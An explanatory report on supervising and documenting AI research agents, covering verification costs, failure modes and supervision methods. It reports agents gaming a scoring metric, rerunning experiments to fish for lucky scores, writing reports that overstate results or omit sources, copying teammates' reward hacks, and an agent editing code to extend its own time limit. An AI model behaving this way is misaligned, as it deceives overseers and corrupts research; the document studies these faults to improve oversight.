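# Governing AI systems that do research: supervision, graded trust and documentation

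## What are AI research agents, and why does their work need governing?

An AI research agent is an AI system that carries out at least one stage of a research project and chooses its own steps within that stage. Most agents consist of a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini), a set of tools such as web search or a code interpreter, and a program that runs the model in a loop. The model picks an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks again. Scientists now use these agents to review literature, write and run analyses, design experiments and draft papers. Governing them means deciding what an agent may do unattended, who checks its results, and which records of the work must be kept.

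*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an autonomous research agent when "the system, not a human, selects the next action", which excludes single prompts where a person drives every step. Suppose a biologist wants to know which genes earlier studies have tied to a liver disease. A chatbot gives her a list, and she decides what to do next. An agent given the same question as a goal might search the databases, download three data sets, write a script to merge them, find that the script drops half the patients, fix it, and return an hour later with a ranked list. Both systems can use the same language model. The definition covers systems that only propose hypotheses as well as those that go from an idea to a finished manuscript.

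The difference matters for governance because the biologist's ranked list depends on a dozen small intermediate choices (which data sets, which patients, which statistical test) that she did not make and may never look at.

### The stages of research

There are many ways to divide research into stages. The research group Epoch AI, in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), split the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, then used the six categories in *Research acceleration* (2026) to sort the work that its own researchers hand to agents. Epoch AI drew up the list for AI research, but most of it carries over to other fields. Take a team that wants to know whether deleting duplicate documents from a language model's training data makes the model better at arithmetic:

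1. Decide: the team picks this question over four others that compete for the same computers.
2. Design: someone specifies the two versions of the training data, the size of the model and the arithmetic test.
3. Build: someone writes the program that finds and deletes the duplicates.
4. Run: the two models train for three days while somebody watches for crashes.
5. Analyze: someone compares the two scores and works out whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.
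6. Communicate: someone writes the memo that tells the rest of the company.

Agents can work in any of these phases, but so far they do much more in some than in others. OpenAI sorted the text its coding agents generated into categories and found that every category grew between January and August 2026. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January, and technical help and run monitoring have grown noticeably since. High-level planning remained a tiny share. The measure is crude, since a decision to drop a project may take one sentence while the code for it takes thousands of lines. But it fits OpenAI's own account of how the work is divided. The company counts its agents as a "research intern" able to finish well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction, but people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy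 a system.

### Robot scientists and their records

Machines that choose their own experiments are older than language models. Adam, a "robot scientist" that began work at the end of 2005, looked for the genes behind certain yeast enzymes that biologists knew existed but could not yet match to a gene. According to *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, Adam inferred likely candidate genes by combining a logical model of yeast metabolism with a genome database and a search for similar gene sequences. Robotic arms and incubators then grew yeast to test the inference. *Representation of research hypotheses* reports that Adam could start about 1,000 new experiments a day. A later robot, Eve, found drug candidates against *Plasmodium vivax*, a malaria parasite, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology*. Both robots worked in narrow domains, and Ding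 and colleagues point out that both logged their hypotheses and where these came from in a machine-readable form. *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research*, written by Adam's builders, describes a full record as "a natural by-product of the way they [robot scientists] work".

Unlike earlier research systems, language-model agents will take on almost any question that a person can put into words, and they often leave no full record of their work. Their intermediate work comes out as free text, scripts and abandoned attempts that nobody is obliged to keep. Ding and colleagues examined 24 runnable systems, 22 of them from the language-model era. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% had the random seeds or execution traces (logs of what the agent did) that another researcher would need to reproduce a run. The sample is small and leans toward AI research.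 These gaps in the record are avoidable, since an agent's actions pass through software that could log them.

### Cheap results, expensive checks

José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before the team had published the answer, he described the problem to Co-Scientist, an agent from the AI company Google DeepMind. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, and the first matched the team's answer. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) opens with this case to show how much time an agent could save. The case also shows that an agent's explanations still need testing. Penadés could tell that the top explanation was right because his laboratory had already done the work. A scientist without those results would have had five plausible explanations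 and would still have had to decide which to test first.

The essay's title comes from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science advances through conjectures and refutations. Google DeepMind argues that agents have made conjectures abundant and fairly cheap to produce, but that refuting them is still slow and expensive because it depends on laboratories and institutions.

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) of Purdue University describe giving groups of ordinary coding agents a short statement of scope, access to the literature and computing tools, and an instruction to make real progress and not stop. They supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced notes, journal-length drafts and computer-checkable proofs on five topics in optimization and the physical sciences. The researchers estimate that a full review would take them months.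 They have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, but they cannot yet say how much of the rest is sound.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, provides the broadest figures on how widely scientists use AI. It combines about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized scientific AI models, and a survey of 637 working scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Nearly half of the surveyed scientists used some form of AI every day. Time savings averaged just under seven hours a week, but this average covers only the scientists who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). Most of the saved time went into more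 research.

Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the time saved checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and three quarters. About 44% of the scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, toward stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

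These figures are the scientists' own estimates, and they cover AI of every kind, including chatbots, not just agents. The researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have brought in too many frequent users of AI. Google also sells some of the tools, though it would have little reason to advertise that users lose a good part of the time they save. A more serious gap is that the study did not look at the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog, as Codreanu told Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, though he suspects that many are worth considering. If he is wrong, part of the backlog consists of bad ideas, and laboratories need better ways to sort hypotheses more than they need extra bench space.

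Usage logs offer a partial cross-check. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request called for greater expertise, where errors are hardest to spot. The logs omit any checking done outside the chat, so a third probably understates how often the scientists checked.

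### Why checking is quick in mathematics and slow at the bench

The effort needed to check a result varies greatly between fields. In mathematics, an agent can write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer then verifies every step. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its agents had spent 88 hours producing a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Putting the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours, Gusev and Bernal Neira recount. Much of computer science is similar, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. People absorb the results more slowly than computers check them. Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's work on a mathematics agent called Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion", in which AI generates breakthroughs faster than mathematicians can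 review them.

Computing alone cannot settle whether a drug candidate works in living cells. Gary Peltz of Stanford University wanted existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. He picked two candidates himself and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and promoted regeneration. Google DeepMind presents this as a success for the agent, and it was, but laboratory tests were still needed to find out which of the agent's three picks did not have both effects.

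Robotic laboratories can help, but they are expensive and suit some fields better than others. Google DeepMind acknowledges that cell lines still need time to grow and reactions need time to finish. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can currently automate some chemistry but little else, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Fields that work entirely on computers fall somewhere in between. They can test a hypothesis on a computer, but Codreanu said they are still limited by access to computing power, the price of large simulations and the supply of good data. Google DeepMind thinks the gap between proposing hypotheses and validating them is widening in most disciplines.

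### Who can control what

People can respond to this gap at several points. Supervision means directing, watching, interrupting and approving an agent's work while it is under way. Agents still need a good deal of it. At OpenAI, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Verification means checking a result once the agent has produced it, and can be done by a computer, another AI system or a person. Graded trust means reducing the checking for a stated kind of task as measured evidence of reliability accumulates, and restoring it if the evidence no longer shows reliability. Documentation means keeping records, from the raw log of an agent's actions to the published account of how the authors used AI. The four depend on each other. Grading trust requires error rates, which come from verification, and verification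 is far easier when a record exists.

All of this work falls to people and organizations. The reason, according to *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, a position paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, is that when science adapted its safeguards in the past, it could assume contributors whom others could question and sanction, and AI agents break that assumption. An editor can ask an author to explain a strange result, and a university can discipline one who made it up, but neither can hold an agent accountable in these ways.

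The researcher, who is closest to the work, chooses the task, the data and the tools, and decides where the agent must stop and wait and whether to read the output before signing it. The employer, a university or a company, controls which agents its staff may use and on what data, how much computing they can use, and what counts toward promotion. It also trains new researchers. Google DeepMind suggests that science students may need periods of work without agents to develop the judgment to catch an agent's mistakes, much as mathematics students still prove theorems unaided.

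AI developers control some features of a system that users cannot add later, most importantly how well it signals uncertainty. Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction, so biologists know when to use another method. The company says nobody has yet achieved the same for open-ended scientific reasoning.

Funders decide how much money goes to checking research. They can pay for bench space, shared facilities and automated laboratories, and they can change how they choose among applicants now that a well-written proposal is no longer strong evidence of merit. The UK's Medical Research Council has already brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants. Journals and conferences decide what gets published. They can require authors to say how they used AI, and they can let reviewers use agents for tasks such as finding errors.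 Many venues forbid this use, but according to Google DeepMind, many reviewers do it in secret.

But research reaches a journal last. Gusev and Bernal Neira observe that every publication system expects the author to have checked the work and to take responsibility for it before reviewers check it again. When a researcher can produce more than one person can read, the author's check is missing, and in their view no amount of additional review can replace it.

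## What goes wrong when an AI system does the research?

Readers of a finished paper do not see the studies the agent never found, the better experiments it never considered or the runs it discarded. Ding and colleagues name four weaknesses that a complete manuscript can conceal: a comparison with a weak rival method, a run nobody can reproduce, an invented citation, and a result picked afterwards from many attempts.

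Most of the evidence comes from machine learning, where outsiders can often inspect the code. This evidence quickly goes out of date. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that a limit measured on one model is evidence about that model at that time, and that since 2019 newer models have exceeded such limits within months.

### Literature review

The most damaging mistake in a literature review may be an omission. Suppose the biologist's agent ranks a gene first because four studies tie it to the liver disease, but misses two larger studies that looked for the link and didn't find it. Nothing in the report shows that those two studies exist, so she will notice the gap only if she already knows the field well.

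*Agon* (2026) describes a research system in which one agent acts as the scientist and another writes the code. The scientist agent overlooked papers. After a person noticed, the developers added a separate process that reads the literature exhaustively.

An agent can also read widely and use little of what it read. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, and asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. The agents' literature searches impressed the reviewers, but a careful reader could see that the finished papers' reference lists were short, with 16 and 36 sources against 52 and 69 in the human versions.

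A citation to a real paper that does not support the claim is harder to spot than a citation to a made-up paper, because the reader has to open the source and find the relevant passage. *ScientistOne* (2026) presents a research system built to tie every claim to evidence, but still lists checking whether citations support their claims as an open problem.

Language models can invent references with plausible titles and authors, and the formatting doesn't show that they are fake. ScientistOne's developers audited 75 AI-written papers and found that up to 21% of references were invented, depending on the system.

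A system that checks its references can invent far fewer of them. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of cooperating agents that takes the problem from a published machine-learning paper, tries to beat the published method and writes up the result. In September 2026, running on Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, a version without a reference check invented 19 of 1,817 references, or about 1%. An audit of 1,814 references across 49 papers written with the check on found none invented.

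Software that checks for fake references can flag a real source as invented, because workshop papers, theses and technical reports are often missing from the indexes it searches. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined the references in a set of AI survey papers, with people settling the doubtful cases by hand. It found that about 0.1% were fabricated, a rate so low that the researchers dropped their earlier projections of errors accumulating from one survey to the next. Like the audit of ScientistTwo, this study tested whether each source exists, so a paper could pass and still misrepresent the sources it cites.

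### Experiment design

An agent can spoil an experiment before it starts by swapping the question for an easier one or by planning a test too small to answer it. Statisticians call the second problem low power. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate from 50% to 60%. With 20 patients in each group, a standard test will detect the difference only about one time in ten. Detecting it four times in five takes nearly 400 patients per group. An agent that runs the small test, finds no significant difference and concludes that the drug does not work has almost no evidence for that conclusion, but it can still write a tidy paper reporting a negative result.

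Kirgis and colleagues saw both problems. They used a method they call shadow evaluation. An agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public, so it cannot look up the answer, and people who wrote the paper grade the result as they would a conference submission. One question concerned how far people can control the personas, or characters, that language models take on. The other was how to build a detector that warns when the data given to a model that works with tables no longer resemble the data it learned from. In mid-2026 the researchers gave each agent six days, $3,000 worth of model use, computing time for experiments and open access to the web.

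The agents did all the engineering. They fixed crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete manuscripts. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6.

The logs show that the detector agent considered six approaches and discarded them all within fourteen hours, after small tests using shifts in the data that it had created artificially. After failing to build a detector from the model's internal signals, it changed the question and argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called that step "a huge leap". The personas agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

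Each agent could also send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. In fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started over.

Someone reading the finished paper may miss these problems. The agents reported their tests honestly, and a long, cautious negative result looks like careful work. Only someone who knows the question would see that a handful of hand-picked examples could never have settled it. Nguyen and his co-authors had spent months on the same problem, and Kirgis and colleagues doubt that a conference reviewer with a few hours would judge the paper as well.

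Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The core team discloses that it is known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. Perhaps more important, the task required a paper and gave the agent no way to report failure, which may have made a negative result more likely. But the main complaints were about the choice of data and the reasoning, and these would be faults under any approach.

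A rerun of the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own Codex software, went wrong in much the same way. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, and had little left for testing the one it chose. It did find and work with data that had shifted in the real world, whereas the Claude agent had used such data only in a few final experiments.

Agents can also misjudge how much checking their work needs. In *Agon*, the scientist agent recorded that no audit was necessary. The developers added an auditor agent anyway after 22 rounds of work, and all 105 of its later audits found problems that had to be dealt with before work could continue. These results show that the scientist agent judged its own work poorly, but they do not show how serious the problems were, because an agent whose job is to find fault will usually find some.

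### Analysis

Training involves chance, so the same method scores differently from run to run. Suppose a change to the method has no effect, and scores follow a bell curve around the true value with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the true value, and the best of a hundred about 2.5 points above it. An agent that reports only its best run can therefore present noise as a discovery, and the reader can't tell how many other runs there were.

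Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, doing this in a test by Epoch AI. The test asked whether a model could invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a language model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, and no internet access.

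On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also slowed training considerably. When the researchers compared runs of similar duration and excluded improvements outside the task, the figure dropped to 15%. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. When progress stalled, both agents reran nearly identical training and relied on chance to raise the score. In the transcripts, both recognized that this would inflate their results, and Fable 5 called some of its reruns fishing.

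Fable 5's score may understate what the model could do, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Kirgis and colleagues left it out of their own study for that reason. The limits would not explain the fishing, though, which Sol also did.

In other cases an agent finds a way to score well without solving the problem. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, ran into this in a study where the agents also did very well. The problem was how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

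gap recovered = (method's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (score after training on correct answers − weak teacher's score)

If the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right and a student trained on correct answers gets 80%, a method that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

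The agents gamed the scoring. Some found patterns in the data that revealed the right answers without the weak teacher's help. Some used the scoring system to recover answers that the researchers had hidden. Others kept the luckiest of many similar runs and built on it. The researchers had worked hard to close such loopholes in advance but had predicted none of these. When they patched the loopholes, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

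Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's shorter account from April, reports that the researchers caught the gamed entries and disqualified them. The gaming would have been hard to detect from the results alone, because in mathematics and coding, methods that exploited quirks of the data also did well on a common check for shortcuts, a second set of questions that were harder or came from a different source.

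Even the legitimate score of 0.97 should be discounted somewhat. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so in effect they were practising on the test data. The two human researchers also only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Results on new kinds of task are a better guide to what the agents found. Their best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still about double the human baseline for coding. Their second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse.

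The researchers then tried one of the agents' stronger methods, which had scored 0.78 in the original setting, on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system. The method improved performance by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that their simple way of eliciting the model's judgments caused this, and they tried only one idea. But they also observe that the agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they were given. A method that does this can work in the original experiment and fail elsewhere.

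Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant gaming in the logs and code. Their agents began with attractive claims but dropped them when the evidence went the other way. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved well in their rerun but fished for lucky scores in Epoch AI's test, so the model alone cannot explain the difference. Agents may be more likely to game a task that asks them to raise a single number, and more likely to settle for an easier question when given an open one. If so, it would make sense to look for different faults depending on how the task was set, though a handful of runs is too few to establish this.

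### Writing up

Both agents in Epoch AI's test wrote reports that made their work sound better than it was. They described their mechanisms in detail, although these had little effect, and barely mentioned the earlier methods they had drawn on, as their own reasoning showed. Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns in passing, and only for some of the measures, while Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye note that the reports were not directly untrue. A reader could therefore check every sentence and still believe that the agent had invented something useful. The researchers had to examine each result themselves.

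In other cases the paper describes work that never took place. The audit in *ScientistOne* found fictional method sections and scores reported on the wrong scale. ScientistTwo had a milder form of the problem. The method described in the paper matched the code in only 38 of 49 papers before a repair step, and in all 49 after it. The reported scores were reproducible in all 49 papers even before the repair, so a reviewer could have rerun the code, got the published number and still had a false account of how the system produced it.

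The audit measures the same property that the repair targets, so the perfect score does not rule out other kinds of mismatch. It does suggest that developers can fix this sort of error once they look for it. The agents in the Kirgis study also caught some of their own errors. Five times, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and each time the main agent, which had been told to double-check, found the mistake before the final draft.

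Cautious wording doesn't guarantee that a paper is clear or that its conclusions are sound. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the personas paper, found it "dense and heavily hedged", often to the point that he could not tell what the agent had done. The detector paper was full of qualifications but still drew a sweeping conclusion from a few failed attempts.

### When agents copy one another

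Research systems often run several agents that read each other's work. The nine agents in the Anthropic study shared findings on a forum and exchanged code. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating can spread between agents in the same way. The 17 preregistered experiments used 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions were not to tailor the code to the test, and to stop and explain if the task could not be finished as specified. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that could open a shared record and see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, and 4% when the record held only honest work.

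To find out why, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only how the cheat was described in the record. In one comparison, 96% of agents copied the cheat when it was marked as accepted. Adding a single line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut this to 68%. Announcing that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led some agents to cheat even when they had no cheat to copy. With the announcement, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

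Acceptance of a cheat seems to act as permission to copy it, but this can't be the only reason agents cheat, because many copied cheats that the system had rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that the record also shows agents how to cheat, since it contains code that passed a faulty test every honest solution had failed.

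The habit carried over to new problems within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. Most of the difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels showing which work the system had accepted, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Warnings from honest agents held the spread to 12%, but warnings worked much less well when a cheat was labeled as accepted. In a separate experiment with small teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning when the cheat had that label, compared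 with 20% when the same cheat had no label.

Cheating rates varied widely between models. Among agents running GPT-4.1, 9% cheated when the record held no accepted cheat and 86% when it held one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the rates were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so which models cheat most may depend on the setting.

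All the tasks were programming problems that no agent could solve honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Nobody knows how often a first cheat appears in a working research team, or whether shortcuts in, say, data cleaning would spread as easily. If they did, a reader would have little chance of noticing, because ten agents that had picked up the same shortcut could look like ten independent confirmations. In the experiment where Vaid checked, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a search for duplicated text would have found nothing.

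### Results from newer models

Epoch AI has repeated its training test with newer models, but it no longer tested invention because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. Both showed signs of memorizing its details, yet neither fully solved the task. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, and its report did not mention the source. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out an idea is still a bottleneck, even when a model does not have to come up with it.

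Results on everyday research work are also mixed. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including planning research projects, and graded the work by the standards they apply to people. In October 2026, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of the six models in a further test in November, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard for an employee.

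Those scores will soon be out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update from the independent evaluator METR, reports fast progress in the skills that matter for AI research and growing difficulty in measuring it. Progress is also hard to measure with shadow evaluations. Each one needs a good unpublished paper and several days of its authors' time, and the question can be used only until the paper comes out and the next model trains on it.

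## How do people supervise a research agent while it works?

Many of these faults begin long before the agent writes its paper, and supervision is meant to catch them while there is time to correct them. The agent that dropped six approaches to a detector within fourteen hours still had five days and most of its money left. A person who checked on it the next morning could have sent it back to work.

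People supervise agents in five main ways. They approve each action, set checkpoints between stages, watch the run and interrupt it if needed, monitor the whole sequence of actions, or review only the outcome. To compare these, suppose a pharmacologist asks an agent whether dizziness, the main side effect of a new blood-pressure drug, depends on the patient's age. The agent will review the published papers, plan an analysis and run it on the records of 20,000 hospital patients.

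### What the supervisor fixes beforehand

Whether a drug's side effect gets worse with age can depend on how the risks are compared. Suppose that among patients under 65, 2% of those on an older drug and 4% of those on a new one report dizziness, and that among patients 65 and over, the figures are 5% and 9%. The new drug adds two percentage points of risk in the younger group and four in the older group, so the side effect seems to get worse with age. But the drug multiplies the risk by 2 in the younger group and by only 1.8 in the older group, so on that scale the side effect gets slightly milder. Both calculations are correct, so an agent that can choose between them after seeing the data can report either answer. The pharmacologist therefore chooses the scale before the agent sees the data.

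She also gives the agent only a read-only copy of the records, with names removed, and cuts off its internet access during the analysis. The agent drafts an analysis plan after its literature review, and she finalizes it before the agent opens any patient data. The plan states which patients to include, how to measure dizziness, which other illnesses to adjust for, and which single comparison will decide the answer.

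Finally, she sets a stopping rule. The agent must stop after the planned comparison and two named robustness checks, or after 20 hours of computing, and it may report that the data are inconclusive. The limit has to be set in software that the agent can't change. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes Sakana AI's tests of its AI Scientist, an early research agent. When experiments ran past their time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

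Even people who test agents for a living disagree about how much to specify in a prompt. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that compared short prompts, which gave only the goal, the data and the desired output, with long ones that added intermediate steps and helper code. In one small experiment, the agent did a little worse with the short prompt, but the long one cost more to run. Long prompts also take up the supervisor's time, and if the pharmacologist has to write out every step, she might as well do the analysis herself.

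### Approving each action

Under the strictest arrangement, the agent stops before every command and waits for a person to approve or reject it. In the drug study, it would ask before it downloaded a paper, opened the patient file, installed a statistics package or ran a script. Checking each command can prevent a single harmful act, such as sending patient records to an outside service.

Approval prompts offer limited protection against errors in the analysis, because a request to run a script looks the same whether the script excludes the right patients or the wrong ones. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 incident reports about agents and computer files. Prompts that gave users too little information contributed to 31 of the incidents. Automatic approval contributed to 80, and some users had switched it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. The reports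 only cover failures, so they can't show how often a prompt helped someone stop a bad command.

This approach demands the most attention of the five. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, only 47.7% of survey respondents believed that they read permission requests carefully. The study also cites a figure that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may be harmless. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a careful approver has to keep in mind the agent's goal, its plan, its earlier actions and the possible side effects of the next one, and that current interfaces are not built to support this.

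Fixed rules can replace many of the prompts. Some developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) set "deny lists" of things the agent may never do. The pharmacologist gets much the same protection by cutting off the agent's internet access, which she only has to do once.

### Checkpoints between stages

With checkpoints, the agent works freely within a stage but cannot begin the next one until a person approves. The pharmacologist might set three checkpoints. After the literature review, she checks whether the agent found the two trials she knows of that reported no age effect. After the planning stage, she checks how many older patients had dizzy spells, since a few dozen cases might be too few to show a difference. After the data preparation, she checks how many patients were dropped. If only 11,400 of 20,000 remain, she asks why. Perhaps the agent dropped everyone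 with a missing blood-pressure reading, and most of them were over 80.

*NORA* (2026) describes an agent for geographical data analysis that pauses at nine points. At one of them, it needs explicit approval before it replaces real data with synthetic data. The same rule would suit the drug study well, because without it an agent that failed to load the hospital's records could invent plausible patient data and use it to complete a paper.

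Checkpoints take far less attention than approving every action, and they may also produce better work. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven levels of human involvement in a small test on ten machine-learning topics. Pausing at a few important decisions, such as the choice of hypothesis and the design of the experiment, led to better papers than either full autonomy or approval at every stage. *PaperClaw* (2026) reported a more modest result, in which a run with human guidance and a fully autonomous run both scored 7.0, while an autonomous run that stalled before producing any measurements scored 3.0. The runs were on different topics, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that human guidance mostly helps runs that would otherwise fail.

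The main weakness is that the supervisor sees each stage only after it has ended, and often only through the agent's summary. Liu and colleagues also built a feature that pauses the agent when the system's estimated uncertainty is high, and pauses it less often at stages the researcher has usually approved. This saves the researcher's attention, but a researcher who approves out of habit will teach the system to stop pausing for approval. If the system's estimated uncertainty about a bad plan is low, the agent may not pause at all.

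### Watching and interrupting

A supervisor can also let the agent run, follow its progress and step in when something looks wrong. This works well for obvious problems, such as an agent repeating the same failed command or spending half its budget on a side question, but only someone who knows where to look will notice subtler ones.

In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to decide, frame by frame, whether a fruit fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher checked the agent's work with a simple plot of the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposition, and if they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The plot takes seconds to read, but it can miss some errors. For example, the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts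 from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame, and the plot will still look plausible.

The pharmacologist could watch a running table of dizziness by age among patients on the older drug. The rate should rise with age, so if it were flat, she would know that the agent had scrambled the records. But the table would still look right if the agent had used each patient's current age instead of their age at the first prescription.

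People are not very good at noticing an agent's silent errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. The participants were confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could reveal the particular fault.

Constant watching uses up most of the time that the agent was supposed to save, so people usually check in only occasionally. In *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026), a physicist supervising an agent that was building cosmology software intervened only after several sessions without progress. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), people stepped in when results on a neural-network design stopped improving, and told the agent to look for new structures instead of adjusting settings. They also made it read its whole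 research log at the start of each session. Both approaches require less attention, but a supervisor who waits for the agent to get stuck won't notice when it is progressing rapidly in the wrong direction.

### Monitoring the whole trajectory

Some faults appear only across a sequence of actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is named after this problem. In the drug study, the agent may read a patient's age, postcode and admission date. Each looks harmless on its own, but the three together may be enough to identify the patient.

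The same thing can happen with statistics. Suppose the agent tries twelve definitions of dizziness, each for a sensible reason, and reports the one that gives a significant difference between age groups. If age makes no difference and the twelve tests are independent, the chance that at least one will come out significant at the usual 5% level is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

Real definitions of dizziness overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but still well above 5%. A supervisor who approved each run separately might find nothing wrong with any of them. Trajectory monitoring means judging the whole sequence. Here, a simple program could count the comparisons and raise an alarm when the agent goes beyond the plan. For less predictable faults, a second AI model can read the log as it grows.

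*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) offers some evidence that logs contain the information a monitor needs to detect flawed research. The researchers had an AI auditor look for four kinds of flaw in research by AI systems. When it saw only the finished paper, its accuracy was close to chance. With the logs and code, it was much more accurate on all four, partly because it could compare the reported result with every result the system had obtained. The auditor worked after the run had ended, so the test doesn't show that a live monitor would detect flaws in time.

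Trajectory monitoring takes little human attention until an alarm goes off. Then someone has to read the log and decide whether the alarm is real, and frequent false alarms would bring back the habit of clicking through without reading. A monitor can also miss an error in an ordinary-looking sequence, such as the wrong age calculation, which would take the same number of steps as the right one.

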